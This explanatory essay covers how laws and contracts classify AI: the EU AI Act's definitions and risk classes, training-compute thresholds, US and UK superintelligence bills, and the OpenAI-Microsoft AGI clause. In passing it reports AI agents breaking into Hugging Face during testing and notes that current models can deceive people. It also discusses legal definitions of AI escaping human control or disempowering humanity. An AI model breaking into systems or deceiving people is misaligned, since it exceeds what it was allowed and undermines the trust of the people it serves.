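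| Accumulating harms | From simple to advanced | Varies | Many everyday services | Whole societies |

Robodebt is the least capable system in the table but is known to have harmed the most people, and a capability tier would not have helped predict how many.

A system's tier mainly indicates an upper limit on the kinds of harm it can do. In Baum's formula for takeover risk, *P*<sub>K</sub> is a probability and can't be more than 1, so the risk *R* can't be more than *P*<sub>T</sub>. A system with no chance of being able to take over therefore poses no takeover risk, whatever its goals. Similarly, no instructions could have made the Robodebt program break into a company's network.

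This limit applies only to a particular system in a particular setup. A better harness, new tools or a thousand other agents can raise it, and a person can supply an ability the system lacks, as a chemist could for the drug-design model. The limit is also least certain for the most capable models, because tests can miss some of a model's abilities.

Knowing the limit of a system's capabilities is more useful for simpler systems, but that limit doesn't measure how much harm they could do. A hospital buying a rule-based program to schedule appointments can safely ignore the possibility that the program will plan a cyberattack, but it still needs to know how many patients would miss treatment if one of the rules were wrong.

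## How laws and contracts use tiers

Lawmakers often first learn about AI as a series of stages. In a July 2026 memo for a committee on AI and data centres, the North Dakota Legislative Council (2026) described AI as "progressing through three main stages": narrow AI, AGI and superintelligence. Few laws in force use those stages. Most classify AI by method, use or training compute, although several bills from 2025 and 2026 would classify it by intelligence. AGI has mattered more in the contract between OpenAI and Microsoft than in legislation.

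### Method: what counts as an AI system

The European Union's 2024 AI Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that has some autonomy, may adapt after release, and "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions or decisions. Its preamble excludes software that only carries out rules written by people, which puts the Act's boundary close to the line between the algorithmic and statistical tiers. However, the Act also covers some programs that DARPA would put in its first wave because they draw conclusions from knowledge encoded by experts.

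In February 2025 the European Commission, the EU's executive, published guidelines on doubtful cases of what counts as an AI system. They exclude ordinary spreadsheets and databases, very simple forecasts (such as using the average of past prices to predict the next one), and chess programs that search through moves and judge positions by a fixed formula, a category that might include Deep Blue.

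Suppose a benefits office wants to decide which claims to check for overpayment. It uses logistic regression, a standard statistical method, to fit a formula to 50,000 old claims:

*z* = −4 + 0.8*a* + 1.2*b*

Here *a* is the number of times the claimant moved house in the past year, and *b* is 1 if the claimant is self-employed and 0 otherwise. The estimated probability of an overpayment is 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)). For a self-employed person who moved twice, *z* is −1.2 and the probability is 23%. For an employee who didn't move, *z* is −4 and the probability is about 2%.

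The numbers −4, 0.8 and 1.2 came from the data, not from the office, so this is statistical learning. The formula also turns an input into a prediction, so it looks like an AI system under the wording of the Act. But the Commission's guidelines exclude some uses of linear and logistic regression, on the grounds that these methods can infer but don't go beyond basic data processing. That passage is about mathematical optimisation, so lawyers could argue over whether it applies to a program that scores people. The guidelines aren't binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final say.

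If an experienced official had written the same formula by hand, every claimant would get the same score and face the same risk of a wrongful investigation. But the program would fall outside the Act because a person wrote its rule.

The AI Act's list of high-risk uses includes systems that public authorities use to decide whether to reclaim benefits. Robodebt did this, but with an averaging rule that people had written, so a European copy would probably have fallen outside the Act. Other laws on benefits and personal data would still have applied.

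### Regulating risks without defining AI

Jonas Schuett, a researcher in AI governance, argues in *Defining the scope of AI regulations* (2023) that lawmakers shouldn't use the term "artificial intelligence" to set the scope of a law. A good legal definition should cover what needs regulating and little else, and it should be precise, understandable, practical to apply and able to survive changes in technology. Schuett finds that existing definitions of AI don't meet these requirements. He proposes that lawmakers start with the risk they want to reduce and then name its main sources. These may be technical approaches such as reinforcement learning, applications such as facial recognition, or capabilities such as acting on the physical world.

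For the benefits office, this would mean a rule about any software that a public authority uses to reclaim payments. The rule would cover the fitted formula, the handwritten copy and Robodebt, and nobody would need to decide which of them was AI.

Such a law still needs a boundary. Someone has to decide whether it covers a spreadsheet, or an official who follows a printed checklist. Technical terms can also become outdated quickly. A law limited to reinforcement learning would have missed GPT-3, which OpenAI trained only to predict text. And lawmakers can name the sources of a risk only if they know roughly where it will come from, which is hard to predict for a model that millions of people will use in different ways.

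Schuett's proposal makes disputes about boundaries more useful, though it doesn't remove them. People would argue about whether a spreadsheet can wrongly take away someone's benefits, which is at least a question about harm, rather than whether logistic regression goes beyond "basic data processing". The proposal works best where the application is known, and much of the AI Act already takes this approach once a system meets the definition of AI.

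### Use: one model in several classes

The AI Act prohibits some uses of AI, puts strict conditions on those it calls high-risk, requires openness about some others, and leaves the rest mostly unregulated. The same language model can therefore fall into different classes depending on how it is used.

| What a company does with the model | Class | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Suggests shoes to shoppers | Minimal risk | Almost none, though a chatbot's users must be told that it is a machine |
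| Ranks job applicants | High risk | Risk management, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy requirements |
| Infers employees' emotions from their voices | Prohibited, except for medical or safety reasons | The company can't do it |

These classes reflect who gets hurt when the system is wrong, which a ranking by intelligence leaves out. A bad shoe recommendation wastes a minute, but a bad ranking of job applicants can keep someone from getting a job. Using a more advanced model doesn't move the shoe shop into a higher class, and the employer stays in the high-risk class even with an old, simple model, as long as that model counts as AI.

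Classifying a system still takes some judgment, because one on the high-risk list can escape the strict rules if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it only does a narrow procedural task such as converting CVs into a standard format. This gives an employer a reason to understate what its software does. The Act limits this by treating any listed system that profiles individuals as high-risk.

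The timetable has been less stable than the classes. The rules for uses such as hiring were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them to as late as December 2027. The bans on prohibited uses have applied since February 2025.

Sorting systems by use also leaves a gap before a model is released. OpenAI's agents were still being tested when they broke into Hugging Face, so nobody was using them for purposes such as hiring or lending. The Act largely exempts research and testing before a system goes on the market. A developer of a general-purpose model also can't list everything its customers will do with it. EU lawmakers therefore added separate duties for developers of such models, and used training compute to identify the models that might need the most attention.

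### Training compute: a number one can check

Developers can estimate the compute of a planned training run with a simple formula:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers in the model, mostly its weights, and tokens are the words and parts of words it reads. Processing each token takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more for each one. If a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, only those are counted.

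Training a hypothetical model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³, or 9 × 10²⁴, operations. The table compares this model with two others.

| Invented model | Parameters | Tokens | Training compute | Above 10²⁵? | Above 10²⁶? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | 100 billion | 15 trillion | 9 × 10²⁴ | No | No |
| Birch | 100 billion | 20 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |
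| Cedar | 500 billion | 40 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | Yes | Yes |

Under the AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities". Its developer must notify the Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The developer of Birch could contest the presumption by arguing that the model doesn't pose such risks, and the Commission could decide that Ash does even though it is below the threshold. These duties began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them with fines a year later.

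California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting both the original training run and later fine-tuning. It would apply only to Cedar. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties: they must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the company decides whether a model's abilities could contribute to a catastrophe. California thus uses compute to decide which companies the law covers, then relies on those companies' own capability thresholds to sort models more finely. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, uses the same compute threshold and is due to take effect in January 2027.

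Compute is a rough guide to danger, but lawmakers have good reasons to use it. A developer can calculate compute before training starts and so know its duties in advance, and an inspector can check the figure against the company's records. A small firm can also see at once that the rules don't apply to it. Test results are harder to use this way because they can vary even when training compute stays the same. Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3, for example, depended heavily on the harness.

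A fixed compute threshold can become too lax for some models and too strict for others. Suppose better training methods cut the compute needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds each year. A model as capable as Birch would then need 4 × 10²⁴ operations after one year and about 1.3 × 10²⁴ after two, which is well below the EU's threshold, but it would be no less dangerous. At the same time, computing gets cheaper, so more developers can cross the threshold with models that are by then ordinary.

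Training compute also leaves out much of what happens after training. It is the same whether a company runs one copy of a model or 1,200 copies that share a message board. A compute threshold would not have covered the drug-design model that proposed toxic molecules, because that model was tiny compared with Ash.

Laws differ in how easily their compute thresholds can be updated. The European Commission can amend the EU's threshold itself, unless the European Parliament or the member states object. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a U.S. Senate bill by the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, would let the energy secretary propose a replacement for its 10²⁶ threshold, but only Congress could bring it into force. This would protect companies from sudden changes by an official, but the threshold might not change for years, even though the bill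 requires the secretary to plan for improvements in efficiency.

### Intelligence: bills to ban superintelligence

On September 3, 2026, the day Brockman welcomed reporters to the AGI era, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that the announcement cited the Hugging Face break-in. Sanders and Casar introduced the bill on September 23 as the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act.

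*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, as summarized by its sponsors, Sanders and Casar, gives two definitions of superintelligence, and a system has to meet only one. The first covers AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. The second covers AI able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing the US government. A person who broke the ban could face up to 20 years in prison, and a company could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty".

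Other accounts of the first definition differ in ways that would matter in court. Stan (2026) reports in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that the bill's text refers to beating human performance in "most" domains or tasks. A system that matched people at 45 of 100 mental tasks, but beat them at none, would arguably meet the definition in the summary, since 45 tasks could be a broad range. It would fail the version Stan describes, which requires a system to beat people, and to do so at most tasks.

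A prosecutor applying the first definition to Astra could cite its results in mathematics and unfamiliar games, and the defence could cite the freelance projects it failed. The jury would then have to decide which tasks count, how many are enough, and whether "human" means an average adult or an expert. Experts on AGI still disagree on these questions. The words "easily be modified" add another difficulty, because a developer might be responsible for what a model could do with a better harness than the one the developer sold.

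American courts can strike down a criminal law that is too vague for people to know what it forbids. When a law is merely ambiguous, they may settle remaining doubts in the defendant's favour. Either rule could make the first definition much narrower in practice than its sponsors want.

The second definition describes the danger more directly, but nobody can safely test whether a system meets it by letting the system try to take over. A court would have to rely on experts' estimates based on separate abilities, such as hacking, strategy and manipulation. Sanders and Casar also don't specify how likely success has to be before a system's capabilities are "sufficient". If experts put a system's chance of taking over at 10%, one juror might find that sufficient while another might have a reasonable doubt.

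Supporters can fairly argue that a loose definition is safer when a mistake could be permanent. That is a good reason to require a review or a pause, which a company can survive if the regulator was too cautious, but it is harder to accept as a reason to send someone to prison.

The bill would also pause work on systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had set rules for them, according to Stan. This threshold would be far easier to apply than these definitions, and it would pause work on Birch and Cedar however intelligent they were. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that the bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as being able to help design weapons of mass destruction, deceive people or modify their own functions. Some current models can already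 deceive people, so a court that read this ban literally could apply it to models that few would call superintelligent.

The bill has little chance of passing. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, noted that the Republican-controlled Congress had struggled to agree even on less sweeping rules. The bill will lapse when that Congress ends in January 2027. In the week Sanders introduced it, President Trump said he would call AI in general "superintelligence" because "artificial" makes it sound fake, Roll Call reported. A statute's definition would override Trump's usage in court, but voters who hear both politicians may not realise that they mean different things by the word.

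### Two other definitions of superintelligence

A year earlier, Hawley and Blumenthal's bill had defined superintelligence as AI that can work autonomously for long periods towards broad objectives, matches or exceeds people across most domains or tasks, and can potentially change its own functions in ways that could get round human control. A system that matched top experts at everything but couldn't modify itself would meet Sanders and Casar's definition but not Hawley and Blumenthal's.

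The 2025 U.S. Senate bill's definition of superintelligence is just as hard to test, but less depends on it. The bill uses it mainly to tell the Department of Energy what to study and plan for, including possible nationalisation. The penalty of at least $1 million a day applies to developers above the compute line who refuse to take part in the testing programme or release a model without taking part. A company could therefore know whether it had to comply without knowing whether its model was superintelligent.

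The *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, a British proposal published in draft by the campaign group ControlAI, defines superintelligence without comparing AI with people. Under the bill, a superintelligence is an AI system that can seriously damage the security of the United Kingdom because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police.

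| Proposal | What makes a system a superintelligence | Consequence of building one |
|---|---|---|
| Sanders and Casar, 2026 | Matching people across a broad range of tasks, or being able to disempower humanity | Up to 20 years in prison |
| Hawley and Blumenthal, 2025 | Long autonomous work, matching people at most tasks, and potentially escaping control by modifying itself | None for building it as such |
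| ControlAI's draft | Being able to defeat the state's main authorities and so seriously damage national security | Up to life in prison |

ControlAI's definition is framed in terms of intelligence but in effect ranks systems by dangerous ability. A system that was excellent at hacking and useless at everything else might qualify if police and intelligence services couldn't stop it, while one that outdid every scientist but posed no threat to the state would not.

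The draft also tries to address the problem of proving an ability before anyone has used it. It lists four "precursor skills": cyberattacks, manipulating people, acquiring money, and developing high-risk technology such as weapons. Developers can commit an offence intentionally or recklessly. If their work materially improves one of the four skills, the court presumes it carried a substantial risk of developing a superintelligence. Prosecutors would still have to show that the developer ignored the risk, or went ahead when a reasonable person with the same knowledge would not have.

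Unlike GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6.2 Astra could get through the UK's simulated company network. An expert would very probably call that a material improvement in hacking, so the presumption would apply to OpenAI's work on Astra. The court could then focus more on the company's tests, warnings and precautions, which leave records, and less on whether Astra resembled a superintelligence. But the offence would be very broad, because almost any general improvement in a model may make it somewhat better at one of the four skills.

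The Labour MP Alex Sobel presented the bill to Parliament in September 2026. The government declined to support it but was considering narrower measures on national security, according to *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026). Bills from individual members rarely become law without the government's help.

Even a single campaign group can use more than one definition. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, a separate measure that Sobel also backed, defines superintelligence as AI that can compromise national security, escape human oversight "and upend international stability". A system that threatened only Britain could meet the bill's definition but not the amendment's.

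### AGI as a trigger in a contract

Microsoft began investing in OpenAI in 2019, and OpenAI excluded AGI from the technology it licensed to Microsoft. This AGI clause began as a kind of safety measure, meant to keep a technology that might transform the world under the control of OpenAI's non-profit board rather than a commercial partner.

Its weakness was that OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, and Fortune (2025) reports that Microsoft was worried OpenAI might do so too early. Suppose a company with revenue of $50 billion a year pays a partner 20% of that revenue until it builds AGI. Declaring AGI would save the company $10 billion a year, and the partner would have an equally strong reason to deny that AGI had arrived.

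The reported $100 billion test would have given both sides a figure that accountants could check, but sources disagree on whether it meant revenue or profits. Willison describes it as profits in a timeline of the clause. The difference is large, since a company can take in $100 billion and still make a loss.

In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft changed their agreement so that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI (OpenAI, 2025). Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products would last until 2032, even if AGI arrived before then. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first. Its share of OpenAI's revenue would also depend on the panel's decision.

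The panel dealt with the conflict of interest, but the experts would still have needed something to measure, and the companies didn't publish the definition the panel was to use. If its members had disagreed as much as Agüera y Arcas, Bach and Goertzel do about Astra, the verdict might have depended mainly on who was on the panel. The new agreement reduced that risk partly by setting fixed end dates for Microsoft's main rights, so that less depended on AGI.

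In February 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft said that their definition of AGI and the process for applying it were unchanged. Two months later they announced another agreement. OpenAI said it would keep paying Microsoft the same percentage until 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft would keep its licence until 2032, but the licence would no longer be exclusive. Willison took the phrase about technology progress to mean that the AGI clause had ended, and The Decoder also reported that the clause was gone.

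Because of the change, Brockman could welcome the AGI era in September without triggering any contract terms. Under the October 2025 terms, a formal declaration of AGI would have sent Astra to the panel, and large payments would have depended on the panel's decision. The contract now uses dates and a cap, which both companies can easily check.

Dates suit a contract about money, because the two sides mostly need to know who pays what and when. They would serve the clause's original purpose poorly, because nobody knows in which year a model will first be too dangerous for a company to share with its commercial partner. A safety promise therefore has to depend on tests of what the model can do.
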